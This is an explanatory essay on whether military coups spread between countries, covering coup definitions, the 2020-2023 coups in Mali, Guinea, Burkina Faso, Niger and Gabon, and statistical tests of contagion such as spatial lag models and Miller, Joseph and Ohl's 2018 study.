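# Do Coups Spread? Coup Contagion and the Sahel Coup Wave of 2020 to 2023

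## What coup contagion means, and the coups of 2020 to 2023

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of power by people who already belong to the state, most often soldiers. Coup contagion is the hypothesis that a coup in one country makes a coup in another more likely. The idea is decades old. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion*, the writer Ruth First thought that Nigeria's coup of January 1966 did more than anything else to make Ghana's coup a month later inevitable.

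The debate revived after August 2020, when officers in Mali removed the president. Over the next three years, soldiers also removed the presidents of Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, and Mali and Burkina Faso each had a second coup, for a total of seven successful coups in five countries. Researchers disagree about whether the earlier coups contributed to the later ones, partly because they do not all count the same events as coups.

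### What counts as a coup

The most used coup dataset comes from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive.

For Powell and Thyne, a coup must target the chief executive. When Nepalese police turned on their officers over bad food rations, nobody challenged the prime minister, so Powell and Thyne class the episode as a mutiny. They also exclude a 1959 case in which the Argentine military forced the cabinet to resign, because President Frondizi stayed in office.

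The perpetrators of a coup must come from inside the state, but not necessarily from the army. Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia, for example, attempted a coup in 1962 that failed because the military did not back him. Overthrows by rebels, crowds or invading armies are not coups, which excludes the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, although it probably would not have happened without the CIA.

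Finally, the act must be illegal. In 2008 a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down, but this does not count as a coup attempt because the law allowed him to apply such pressure. The definition does not require violence, and most coup attempts are bloodless.

The word "overt" also restricts the definition to visible attempts to take power, so it excludes plots and rumours. News organisations often miss plots, which makes any list of them incomplete, and governments have reason to invent or exaggerate them as a pretext for repression. Powell and Thyne also exclude self-coups, in which a sitting ruler seizes powers that the constitution denies him.

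Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Gorbachev in 1991 held power for only three, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week line is somewhat arbitrary. But judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted would require knowing what they wanted, and coup leaders almost always profess to want democracy. Under the seven-day rule, a coup can count as successful even if the resulting junta (military government) collapses within the year.

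These choices change the numbers a great deal. Powell and Thyne built their dataset by checking 1,259 alleged coups from fourteen earlier lists. Nearly two thirds did not meet their definition. Of these, 171 could not be verified as having happened, 167 involved no open attempt to seize power, and 153 were rebel fighting. The final list has 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

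Other datasets define coups differently. Half of the fourteen older lists count only coups by the armed forces, and one includes revolutions. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois records successful coups, failed attempts and thwarted conspiracies, the last of which Powell and Thyne exclude. A third current dataset, Colpus, sorts coups by type. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) uses a version of Colpus that runs to the end of 2022.

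### What it would mean for a coup to spread

Coup contagion means that a coup in one country raises the probability of a coup in another, whether or not a second coup follows. For Niger in 2023, let *p*₁ be the probability of a coup given that soldiers had already taken power in Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso. Let *p*₀ be the probability if those coups had never happened but Niger had the same army, president and insurgency. There was contagion if *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀. It is hard to tell whether coups spread because nobody can observe *p*₀.

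It also does not specify how the odds rise. One way is through a demonstration effect, in which officers see a coup succeed abroad and revise their view of their own chances, or of what is worth attempting. A foreign junta could also raise the odds by promising plotters recognition or help, whether or not they had learned anything from its example.

The rival explanation is shared causes, meaning conditions or shocks that affect several countries and produce coups in each one separately. The Foreign Policy Research Institute compares this to cancer: few cancers pass from person to person, yet rates can rise in a population exposed to the same hazards. Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Sudan are among the poorest countries in the world, and all had had coups before. If shared causes fully explain the coups, *p*₁ equals *p*₀, and the coups would still cluster.

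Coup contagion, which crosses borders, also differs from repeated coups within one country. Political scientists describe a "coup trap", in which poverty makes coups more likely and coups deepen poverty. A first coup can also cause a second more directly, by leaving armed men in charge of a government with no settled rules for replacing them. Mali's 2021 coup, for example, grew out of tension between the officers of the 2020 junta and the transitional government they had set up.

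The seven coups therefore provide fewer than seven cases for judging whether coups spread between countries. If Mali's coup in August 2020 is the starting point, coups could have spread to four other countries: Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. The second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso have some relevance, since Mali's officers removed their transitional president well before Burkina Faso's officers removed theirs, and may have influenced them. But domestic causes alone could readily explain both second coups, so counting them as evidence of spread between countries overstates the case.

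### Seven coups in five countries

The names and dates below come from Chin and Kirkpatrick, the Arab Center Washington DC's *The Coups d'État of the Sahel Region*, and Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*, a summary by the news agency AFP.

| Date | Country | Leader | Ruler removed | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2020 | Mali | Col. Assimi Goïta, with four other officers | President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta | Mutineers from the Kati camp, under mid-level officers of several services |
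| May 2021 | Mali | Goïta, by then vice president | Interim President Bah Ndaw | The military, under officers of the 2020 junta |
| 5 September 2021 | Guinea | Col. Mamady Doumbouya | President Alpha Condé | Army special forces |
| January 2022 | Burkina Faso | Lt. Col. Paul-Henri Sandaogo Damiba | President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré | Mutinous soldiers |
| September 2022 | Burkina Faso | Capt. Ibrahim Traoré | Damiba, head of the January junta | Army officers |
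| 26 July 2023 | Niger | Gen. Abdourahamane Tchiani | President Mohamed Bazoum | The Presidential Guard, under Tchiani's command |
| 30 August 2023 | Gabon | Gen. Brice Oligui Nguema, whom the officers named transitional president | President Ali Bongo Ondimba | Army officers, among them the commander of the Republican Guard |

The first of these began, according to Chin and Kirkpatrick, with a mutiny at Kati, a military camp ten miles north of Mali's capital, Bamako, after a summer of mass protest against Keïta. Soldiers drove into the city in pickup trucks, closed roads, arrested senior officials and surrounded the state television station while crowds cheered. By evening they held the president and the prime minister. Around midnight Keïta announced his resignation on television, saying that he wanted no bloodshed, and the next day five officers dissolved the national assembly. The most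 senior commanders had not supported them. A hospital union later reported four dead and fifteen injured.

The other coups did not all follow this pattern, so if something did spread from one country to the next, it was not a single method. Colonels or more junior officers led the coups in Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso, while in Niger and Gabon the new ruler was the general in charge of the force that guarded the president.

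"Sahel coup wave" is also a loose name. The Sahel is the semi-arid belt along the southern edge of the Sahara. It includes Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whose juntas formed the Alliance of Sahel States in September 2023. Guinea, on the Atlantic coast of West Africa, and Gabon, on the equator in Central Africa, are not in the Sahel in the strict sense. Mali borders Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger. Gabon borders none of the other four countries, though the Arab Center Washington DC places all five in the Sahel and describes them as having common borders.

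Gabon looks like the best candidate for contagion by date but the worst by location. Its coup came 35 days after Niger's, the shortest gap in the series. At the start of the series, more than a year separates Mali's first coup from Guinea's.

Two other takeovers in 2021 fit the list less easily. In Chad, President Idriss Déby died in April during clashes with rebels, and his son Mahamat took control with senior officers. In Sudan, the military had shared power with civilians since the fall of Omar al-Bashir in 2019, until the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seized full power in October 2021.

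Chin and Kirkpatrick list four failed coup attempts between 2020 and 2022. Niger's came in March 2021 and Sudan's that September, followed the next year by one in Guinea-Bissau in February and one in São Tomé and Príncipe in November. In Niger, an air force unit attacked the presidential palace two days before Bazoum's inauguration and fled after half an hour of heavy gunfire. The government praised the presidential guard for its loyalty that night, but the guard overthrew Bazoum two years later.

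### After Gabon

No coup in Africa succeeded for a little over two years after Gabon's. Then there were three attempts within about two months. In October 2025 CAPSAT, an elite unit of Madagascar's army, ousted President Andry Rajoelina during mass protests by young people, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina took his place.

On 26 November officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, three days after an election that both he and his main opponent claimed to have won. General Horta N'Tam, the new head of state, promised elections and a return to civilian rule within a year. A Radio France Internationale report in allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) found on the anniversary that the transition was dragging on and that political parties were facing repression.

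The third attempt, in Benin, failed. Soldiers announced on state television on 7 December that they had taken power, but the government regained full control a day later.

The best-documented attempt of 2026 was against Niger's junta. On 29 August soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani for several hours in the capital, Niamey. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) cites a security source who told AFP that rebel soldiers had tried to enter the presidential palace and that the presidential guard had pushed them back. A diplomatic source added that the guard had retaken the city's air base with Russian help. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, calls the episode an apparent attempt to seize power and traces it to anger among front-line troops over the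 junta's failing war against jihadist groups. He sees similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso, so his account is one of shared causes rather than imitation.

### Why the counts differ

Five sources that cover overlapping years arrive at different totals of successful coups in Africa.

| Source | Years covered | Successful coups | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Kirkpatrick | August 2020 to November 2022 | 7 | Includes Chad and Sudan |
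| Arab Center Washington DC | 2020 to August 2023 | 5 | Puts Chad, Sudan and Tunisia in a separate class of "constitutional coups" |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | 2019 to 2023 | 10 | Reaches ten only with Chad and with Sudan's coup of 2019 |
| Modern Ghana | 2020 to December 2025 | 10 | Leaves out Chad |
| allAfrica (Ben Hammou and Powell) | 2020 to December 2025 | 11 | Includes Chad |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from the choice of dates. The Arab Center's figure is low partly because it counts countries rather than coups; its text describes two coups each in Mali and Burkina Faso. Chad accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows. Read literally, the definition requires a sitting executive to unseat, and Déby was already dead when the officers took power. Those who include Chad can answer that the officers defied the constitution in taking power,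 regardless of who had held it before. Tunisia is easier to classify because President Kais Saied was already in office when he suspended parliament and took over the government in 2021, which makes it a self-coup rather than a coup in Powell and Thyne's sense.

Failed coups are harder to count than successful ones. According to the Arab Center, Bazoum survived a second coup attempt in 2022 while visiting Turkey, but Chin and Kirkpatrick's list for that year doesn't include it. allAfrica's *Mali* mentions a reported coup attempt in Mali in August 2025, after which the authorities arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel.

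The case of Burkina Faso is even less clear. Local media reported that the security forces had foiled a plot on 3 January 2026 and linked it to Damiba, the ruler Traoré had overthrown. Two days later, News Ghana's *Burkina Faso Reports Foiled Coup Attempt Linked to Former Leader* (2026) noted that the government had issued no formal statement and that the BBC, Reuters and Al Jazeera had not covered the story. It also described a series of fabricated coup claims about the country during 2025, including a deepfake video. If plotters are arrested before anyone acts, the case counts as a plot and would not be included in Powell and Thyne's data, though it could be included in the Cline Center's.

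Even when soldiers fight openly in a capital, it can be unclear whether they are attempting a coup. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) calls the events of 29 August a mutiny, and Niger's defence minister said soldiers had taken hostages at a barracks and fired on "certain sensitive sites". If the soldiers wanted ammunition and relief from the front, they resemble the Nepalese police, but if they were trying to reach Tchiani, they were attempting a coup. The reported push towards the palace supports the second reading. Powell, who posts updates to the dataset, tentatively recorded a coup attempt for that date and said larger updates would soon substantially revise the data.

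A coup in a neighboring country gives a nervous ruler a motive to claim that he has foiled one at home. A list that includes alleged plots could therefore make coups appear to spread when only the fear of them had spread. The stricter rule, which excludes alleged plots, also omits real conspiracies that the police broke up in time, and some of those may have been modeled on a coup abroad.

### The "epidemic" and the record since 1960

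In 2021 António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, gave the wave its best-known medical metaphor when he spoke of "an epidemic of coup d'etats" and suggested that weak deterrence by the Security Council had contributed to it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute accepts the word "epidemic" in its plain sense of an unusual number of cases at one time and place. An epidemic in that sense need not be contagious, so figures showing an unusual number of coups do not establish contagion.

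Using Powell and Thyne's data, the institute counts at least 214 coup attempts in Africa between 1960 and 2023, of which 106 succeeded. There were as many attempts in 2021 as in the previous six years combined. Four coups succeeded that year, the most since 1999, and the last year with more than four was 1980.

Colpus, as Chin and Kirkpatrick report it, allows a comparison by decade:

| Period | Coup attempts in Africa | Successful coups |
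|---|---|---|
| 1960s to 1990s, per decade | 37 to 44 | 16 to 26 |
| 2000s | 23 | 8 |
| 2010s | 21 | 10 |
| August 2020 to November 2022 | 11 | 7 |

The eleven attempts from 2020 to 2022 average about 3.7 a year, or 37 a decade, which is at the bottom of the older range for attempts. The seven successes work out to about 23 a decade, well within the older range for successes. Three years is a short period to project from, but by this measure coups in Africa were again as frequent as they had ordinarily been before 2000.

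The return is only partial when measured by the share of countries affected. At the peak in the 1960s, nearly 30 percent of African states had experienced a coup attempt within the previous two years. That share had fallen below 2 percent by 2018, when the continent had no attempts, and stood at 13 percent at the end of 2022. The two measures differ partly because some countries had repeated attempts, with Mali, Burkina Faso and Sudan accounting for six of the eleven. Coups did not rise comparably outside Africa. Chin and Kirkpatrick count one coup in the rest of the world between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2022, in Myanmar in February 2021.

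## How to tell spreading from shared causes

Contagion and shared causes can each make coups cluster as they did in Africa after 2020, so the cluster alone cannot show which one caused it. Statisticians encountered this problem long before anyone studied coups.

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across many peoples. Francis Galton replied that readers needed to know how independent these peoples were, because some might have derived their customs from a common source (quoted in Gilardi 2012, *Interdependence*). If ten tribes took a custom from one ancestor, a researcher has one observation rather than ten. Social scientists now speak of Galton's problem whenever the cases they compare may have influenced each other. Galton worried that people would mistake borrowed customs for independent evidence. In research on coups, people usually make the opposite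 mistake. They conclude that countries copied each other when the countries were similar and had coups for similar reasons.

### Two regions in which nothing spreads

Suppose there are two regions of ten countries each. Every country in the first has a 10 percent chance of a coup each year, and every country in the second has a 1 percent chance. All coups are independent, so no coup causes another. A researcher who has only the dates of the coups asks how often a country has a coup in the year after one elsewhere in its region.

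In the first region, the chance that at least one of the other nine countries had a coup last year is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 percent. In the second it is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 percent. For every 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) in each region, the researcher can expect these numbers:

| Region | Country-years after a coup elsewhere in the region | Coups in those years | Country-years after no such coup | Coups in those years |
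|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent risk | 613 | 61.3 | 387 | 38.7 |
| 1 percent risk | 86 | 0.9 | 914 | 9.1 |
| Both together | 699 | 62.1 | 1,301 | 47.9 |

Within each region, a country's risk is the same whether or not there was a recent coup elsewhere in the region. When the two regions are pooled, the risk is about 8.9 percent after such a coup (62.1 expected coups in 699 country-years) and about 3.7 percent otherwise (47.9 in 1,301). This ratio of 2.4 could be mistaken for strong contagion. It arises because 613 of the 699 country-years that follow a coup belong to the dangerous region, so a recent coup nearby mostly indicates that a country is one of the ten in that region.

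This is the statistical version of the Foreign Policy Research Institute's view that the causes of the recent coups may be better described as endemic (constantly present in one place) than contagious, particularly in the Sahel and Central Africa.

Worldwide totals are even weaker evidence of contagion. World Politics Review's *Don't Blame Contagion for the Resurgence in Coups* (2022) counted six successful coups between January 2021 and early 2022, including one in Myanmar. A global count gives that coup the same weight as Guinea's, although it is hard to see how generals in Myanmar could have influenced colonels in Conakry.

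### What region and year controls remove

Researchers can avoid the problem in the example by comparing each country only with others in its region. In a regression, they do this with region fixed effects, which give each region its own baseline risk. They can then test whether coups are more frequent than usual for that region after a coup nearby.

Researchers also have to account for changes in risk over time. Suppose a single region of ten countries has a yearly coup risk of 10 percent for one decade and 1 percent for the next. The arithmetic is almost the same as before, and when both decades are pooled, coups seem to raise the risk of further coups about 2.4 times. A region baseline doesn't help because there is only one region. The researcher has to let the baseline change over time, either along a straight line, which captures a slow decline, or with a separate value for each year,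 which also captures sudden shocks such as a global recession.

Studies need at least these two controls, but the controls do not account for a shock that is both regional and temporary, because the region baseline averages over all years and the year baseline averages over all regions. The jihadist insurgency in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger is such a shock. A separate baseline for every region in every year would account for it, but would also remove nearly all of any contagion that works through the region as a whole, because every country in the region is exposed to almost the same foreign coups. With this stricter control, a study can only use a measure of exposure that differs between countries in the same region, such as which countries border each other.

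Year baselines can also hide contagion. If Mali's coup had raised the odds of a coup equally in every country, the baselines for the following years would absorb the whole effect and the estimate of contagion would be zero.

Differences between countries within a region create an error in the opposite direction. Suppose five countries in a region each have a yearly coup risk of 18 percent and the other five each have a risk of 2 percent, again with no contagion. A low-risk country has five high-risk countries among the nine others, while a high-risk country has only four. Low-risk countries therefore see a coup elsewhere in the region in 66 percent of years, compared with 59 percent for high-risk countries. Across all ten countries, the average risk is 9.6 percent after a coup elsewhere and 10.7 percent otherwise, so foreign coups appear to protect a country slightly. Controls for income,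 type of regime and a country's own past coups reduce this error to the extent that they capture why some countries are at higher risk than others.

### The spatial lag model

Researchers put these pieces together in a spatial lag model. A simple version for coups is:

logit Pr(*Y*ᵢₜ = 1) = *α*ᵣ + *τ*ₜ + *ρ* Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*C*ⱼₜ + *βX*ᵢₜ

*Y*ᵢₜ equals 1 if country *i* has at least one coup attempt in year *t*, and 0 otherwise. The logit turns a probability *p* into the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which keeps the implied probability between 0 and 1 for any values on the right side of the equation. The term *α*ᵣ is the baseline for the country's region, and *τ*ₜ is the baseline for the year.

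*C*ⱼₜ is the number of successful coups in another country *j* during a window before year *t*, such as the previous two years. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ measures how closely *j* is tied to *i*. The spatial lag is the sum of these coup counts, each multiplied by its weight, and represents country *i*'s total exposure to coups abroad. The coefficient *ρ* measures how that exposure affects the odds of a coup attempt in country *i*. If *ρ* is zero, coups abroad make no difference. If it is 0.5, one more unit of exposure multiplies the odds by about 1.65, and if it is negative, coups abroad make an attempt at home less likely.

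*X*ᵢₜ stands for the country's own characteristics, and *β* for their effects. *X*ᵢₜ should include the country's own recent coups, and the country's weight for itself should be zero. Popular accounts tend to combine the effect of a country's own past coups with the effect of coups in neighboring countries. The University of Maryland's *Africa's Coups and the Role of External Actors*, for example, calls coups contagious because a successful one raises the probability of more "in that country as well as its neighbors". In the model, *β* covers the effect within the same country, and *ρ* covers the effect on its neighbors.

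The researcher has to choose the weights before estimating anything, and each choice is a guess about how coups would spread.

| Weight | Which foreign coups count | Route it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Region | All coups in the same region, equally | A general regional example |
| Border | Only coups in adjoining countries | Direct contact between neighbouring armies and populations |
| Distance | All coups, less the farther apart the two capitals are | Influence that fades gradually |
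| Trade | All coups, in proportion to imports and exports between the two countries | Economic ties and leverage |
| Alliance | Only coups in countries with a formal military alliance | Officers who work together and may copy each other |
| Language | Only coups in countries with the same official language | Shared news sources and colonial history |

Niger's exposure just before its coup in July 2023 depends on how it is measured. With border weights and a two-year window, only Burkina Faso's two coups count, so the lag is 2. Researchers often divide by the number of countries, and Niger has seven neighbours, so the average is 2/7, or 0.29. With members of the regional bloc ECOWAS in place of neighbours, Guinea's coup of September 2021 counts too, and the lag rises to 3. But ECOWAS has fourteen other members, so the average falls to 0.21. Regional weights therefore give Niger higher exposure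 than border weights if total coups matter, but lower exposure if coups per country matter.

The choice of weights matters even more for Gabon. None of its three neighbours had a coup in the previous two years, so under border weights its exposure is zero and its coup counts against contagion. Under language weights, its exposure includes four coups in other French-speaking states, the most recent only five weeks earlier.

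Some proposed routes have no good weight. According to Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021), Ruth First attributed the spread of coups to an old-boy network of soldiers from the colonial armies, and the political scientist Onyeonoro Kamanu pointed to common experiences at places such as Sandhurst, the British military academy. Testing that idea properly would require data on which officers had trained together. A shared official language is a crude substitute because it links countries whose officers may never have met.

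A test's time window matters as much as its weighting. Good Authority objects that statistical tests usually look back three years or less, whereas the 1952 coup by Egypt's Free Officers became an example to others only after Nasser became famous across the region. Officers who probably took that coup as a model seized power six years after it in Iraq, ten years after it in Yemen and seventeen years after it in Libya. A test with a three-year window would record no influence in any of these cases.

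A longer window doesn't solve the problem, though the objection is fair. In a region of ten countries, each with a 10 percent risk of a coup every year, it is practically certain that at least one of a country's nine peers has had a coup in the past seventeen years. Every country then counts as exposed at all times, which leaves no unexposed countries for comparison. Slow influence of the Egyptian kind may be real even if this method can't detect it, but the evidence would then have to come from what the officers read, said and copied.

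Using a single *ρ* also means assuming that every country responds alike. In *The Contagion of Political Conflict in Africa and the World*, Hill and Rothchild (1986) studied political conflict in general, using data for 1962 to 1966 and 1971 to 1975. They found that conflict abroad affected countries with a recent history of strife at home, more so where a few rival groups divided the society. If coups spread in the same way, the average effect across all countries could be close to zero even if a few fragile countries were quite susceptible. To check this, a researcher can multiply the spatial lag by a measure of domestic strife and add the product to the model. The model also has to include strife on its own, because strife probably raises the risk of a coup regardless of what happens in neighboring countries.

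### The first tests, 1962 to 1975

Samuel Huntington speculated in 1962 that a successful coup or insurrection in one country inspires similar groups elsewhere to do the same, but he did not test the idea.

The first test was in Putnam's *Toward Explaining Military Intervention in Latin American Politics* (1967). Contagion was a side question in this study of why the armed forces of twenty Latin American countries intervened in politics to such different degrees, and Putnam explains most of the method in a footnote. He divided time into half-years, which he thought was about the best length for detecting contagion, and counted how many countries had a successful coup in each. He left out failed coups because people disagree about what counts as an attempt and the information was poor. He counted countries instead of coups so that two coups in one country in the same period would not look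 like contagion between countries. He found no evidence of contagion with either half-year or full-year periods.

Putnam found no bunching of coups, and his lack of a control for time strengthens that result, because shared shocks would cause bunching and push a test like his towards a false positive. But twenty countries produce few successful coups in any half-year, so he could have missed a modest effect. Three years later, Manus Midlarsky did find some evidence of contagion in Latin America, though only in certain periods. Taken alone, that could equally mean that coups were more common in those periods for reasons the countries shared.

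Midlarsky (1978) later found a sharper way to look for imitation, using the disorders in American cities in 1966 and 1967. He separated disorders set off by independent events from those in which smaller cities imitated large ones that had already had a disorder. Imitation of this kind runs from large cities to small ones, a direction that a shared cause would not obviously produce. The equivalent for coups would be evidence that officers in minor states act after coups in prominent ones, and seldom the other way round.

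Huff and Lutz studied sub-Saharan Africa in 1974 using descriptive figures. Most strikingly, they found that 38 percent of countries' first coup attempts came in the year after a coup in a neighbouring country. Whether that share is high depends on how often African countries in general had a coup next door, which we can estimate roughly from data in another article of the same period.

In *The Coup d'Etat in Theory and Practice*, Wells counted 27 successful coups in sub-Saharan Africa in the 1960s. The 31 countries in his table had about 290 years of independence between them that decade, so the rate was a little over 9 percent per country per year. If coups had been independent and evenly spread, a country with four neighbours would have had a successful coup next door in about 33 percent of years, and a country with five in about 39 percent. Huff and Lutz's 38 percent is therefore close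 to what chance alone would give. The comparison is rough, because the 27 coups took place in only thirteen countries, which lowers the figure expected from chance, while including failed coups next door would raise it. Even so, Huff and Lutz's figure can't support a claim of contagion.

Wells says in his text that the evidence for contagion "cannot be denied", and he mentions two African waves described by another scholar, one lasting fourteen months from December 1962 and one from November 1965 to February 1966. But he objects that contagion does not predict where a wave will start or which countries will follow, and he says in his abstract that it does not explain the differences in coup activity between countries.

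Wells's data could not have settled whether coups spread, because he gave each country one score for the whole decade: ten points for a successful coup, three for a failed one and one for a plot, divided by years of independence. The scores don't include dates, so they can't show whether one country's coup came before another's. Wells also did not show that domestic conditions were enough to explain the coups. He reports that social, economic and military variables together explained 56 percent of the variation, but he used about fourteen variables on 31 countries. A standard correction for the number of variables cuts the figure to less than 20 percent.

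Li and Thompson's *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis* (1975) made coup contagion a respectable finding. They counted successful and unsuccessful military coups from 1946 to 1970, both worldwide and in selected regions, and compared the totals with three models. Thompson had already compiled a list of coups for the same years, which, according to Powell and Thyne, covered only coups by the regular armed forces.

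The first of the three, the Poisson model, describes events that arrive independently at a constant rate. Under this model, if the average is six coups a year, the variance of the yearly number is also six. In the second, the "contagious Poisson", each event makes further events more likely, so very busy and very quiet years are both more common and the variance exceeds the mean. The third tests for autocorrelation by treating the number of coups in one period as dependent on the number in the period before. Li and Thompson concluded that coups did spread within regions, though the strength of the evidence varied by region and over time.

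A changing level of risk also produces these patterns. Suppose the underlying rate is ten coups a year for ten years and two a year for the next ten, and every coup is independent. The average is six coups a year, but the variance is 22, because the difference between the two decades adds to the ordinary randomness. Adjacent years also resemble each other, with a correlation above 0.6. A researcher who applied these tests would reject the plain Poisson model and find strong autocorrelation, even though there was no contagion.

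King's *Variance Specification in Event Count Models* (1989), which uses coups as one of its examples, shows that differences in risk and contagion can produce the same pattern of yearly totals. If the rate of coups varies between countries or over time according to a gamma distribution, the totals follow a negative binomial distribution. The totals can also follow that distribution if the rate is the same everywhere but each coup makes the next more likely. The two processes then predict the same share of years with no coups, one coup, two coups and so on, so neither a better test nor more years of totals would separate them. The date and place of each coup would help, because they let a researcher track the risk in each country as coups happen elsewhere.

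Regional totals also don't show which country had the coup. A second coup in Syria and a first in Iraq add the same amount to the count for the Middle East, so coup traps within single countries could account for some of what Li and Thompson found. They did not control for region, period or country characteristics. Their totals support the claim that coups clustered in time in some regions, which is weaker than Good Authority's summary that a coup in one country made coups in others more likely.

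### Africa and Latin America, 1989 to 2014

Two later studies, by James Lutz in 1989 and Tormod Lunde in 1991, returned to sub-Saharan Africa. Both found that recent coups in one country increased the likelihood of coups in neighbouring ones, and their evidence is better than any before it. Lunde used successful coups abroad to predict coup attempts in each country, as the spatial lag model does. Both studies included other explanations for coups, and they avoided the error of the two-region example by staying within one region.

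Neither study controlled for the period, which matters more the more Africa's overall coup risk changed over time. The number of coup attempts per decade stayed roughly level until the 1990s, but the rate per country fell from its 1960s peak as more states became independent, so a slow decline may account for part of the association. Shorter shocks are a more serious concern. A drought or a collapse in export prices can hit several neighbours in the same two or three years, and the resulting coups look like contagion in a model without year baselines. The African findings therefore establish that coups clustered among neighbours, even after some allowance for each country's own weaknesses, but not whether the neighbours influenced each other or were hit by the same shocks.

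The one study before 2018 that did control for the period reached the opposite result. In *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap* (2014), Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán assembled data on coups, elections and economic conditions in eighteen Latin American countries over the twentieth century, and found that coups elsewhere in the region made a coup less likely. They mainly studied the coup trap, and found that recent coups at home raise the risk of another while open political competition ends the cycle.

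The contrast with Lutz and Lunde may reflect a difference between the two continents rather than the control for time. The region changed along with the method, and Putnam had found no contagion in Latin America without such a control. It would take a study that used the same method on both continents to separate the two explanations.

Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán suggest that the effect is negative because rulers take a nearby coup as a warning and protect themselves. Some of the effect could also come from the distortion described above, in which stable countries have more coups around them than unstable ones do simply because each country's count excludes its own coups. Their control for recent coups at home should remove part of this distortion. In either case, a negative average doesn't rule out imitation, since the same coup may encourage plotters and alarm rulers, and the estimate measures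 only the net effect.

Lehoucq has since put still more weight on politics within each country. Cambridge University Press' *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (2026), an introduction to his book of that name, attributes some countries' fall into the trap to the structure of political competition and describes how six got out. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian coalitions survived attacks on their authority and negotiated a way out through elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged their rivals' supporters from the security forces and built long-lived dictatorships. All six countries got out in a region where coups were common, which would be surprising if coups nearby made others much more likely, but is compatible with a weak effect.

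By 2014, the only worldwide test had no controls, and the studies with better controls each covered a single region. Michael Miller, Michael Joseph and Dorothy Ohl later examined coups around the world and found no relationship between recent coups in one country and later coups in others, according to Good Authority.

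## The largest statistical test and its limits

Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) published *Are Coups Really Contagious?* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which had published Li and Thompson's article 43 years earlier. By then many politicians and scholars took contagion for granted. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, for example, the presidents of Costa Rica, Ecuador and Guatemala warned of a domino effect across Central America. Miller and colleagues suspected that Li and Thompson had mistaken clustering for contagion, so they ran a new worldwide test with controls for region and time.

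### How the test works

The data are Powell and Thyne's coups from 1950 to 2010, with 448 attempts in the sample, 221 of them successful. The models predict whether a country had at least one coup attempt in a given year, using a spatial lag of recent successful coups in other countries. Every model has a separate baseline for each region and some allowance for change over time.

The test began with seven ordinary regressions, most of which measured exposure as successful coups per country in the region over the previous two years. In all seven, more coups in the region went with a lower risk at home, but the estimate was statistically significant only in the model that predicted successful coups instead of attempts. The effects were also small. The largest was a 0.4 percent drop in the likelihood of an attempt when an additional 10 percent of the region's countries had coups each year. The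 regressions did reproduce familiar patterns, with attempts more common in poor countries, after recent attempts at home, and under regimes midway between democracy and autocracy.

Seven regressions can't settle the question, because a researcher who expects no effect could pick seven models that happen to show none. Extreme bounds analysis addresses this problem by running every combination of reasonable model choices and reporting the full range of results. In the economist Edward Leamer's original version, a result is robust only if it has the same sign in every model. The economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought this too strict, since one odd model among thousands can make any result fail the test. He suggested checking whether about 95 percent of the estimates have the same sign.

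Miller and colleagues varied sixteen choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Nine control variables: income, economic growth, type of autocracy, average democracy in the region, civil violence, international violence, dependence on oil and gas, inequality, size of the military | Each in or out |
| The country's own democracy score | Out, as a straight line, or as a curve |
| Change over time | A straight line, or a separate baseline for each year |
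| Window for coups abroad | One, two, five or ten years |
| End of the window | The end of the previous year, or the day before the country's own first coup of the current year |
| Measure of coups abroad | Total, or average per country |
| The country's own recent coups | In or out |
| Failed coups abroad | In or out |

Fourteen of these choices have two options, one has three and one has four, which gives 2¹⁴ × 3 × 4 = 196,608 models for coups in the same region. Miller and colleagues then repeated the exercise with six other measures of closeness. Five were the border, distance, trade, alliance and language weights described above. The sixth was membership of the same trade community, a cluster of countries that trade heavily with one another.

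They report nearly 1.2 million models in all, which is fewer than seven times 196,608. That number fits if the choice between a total and an average applied only to the five measures that sort countries into groups. The distance and trade weights would then have half as many models each, bringing the overall count to 1,179,648.

### What the models showed

The average estimate for coups in the same region was negative. When Miller and colleagues predicted successful coups instead of attempts, 95.3 percent of the regional estimates were negative and 40.2 percent were significantly negative. By Sala-i-Martin's rule of thumb, that is a robust negative relationship.

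The average estimate was also negative for every other measure of closeness except trade weights, and for most measures at least five in six estimates were negative. Failed coups abroad made little difference either. If plotters were encouraged by successful coups abroad and warned off by failed ones, successful coups should raise the risk and failed ones should lower it, but Miller and colleagues found neither pattern.

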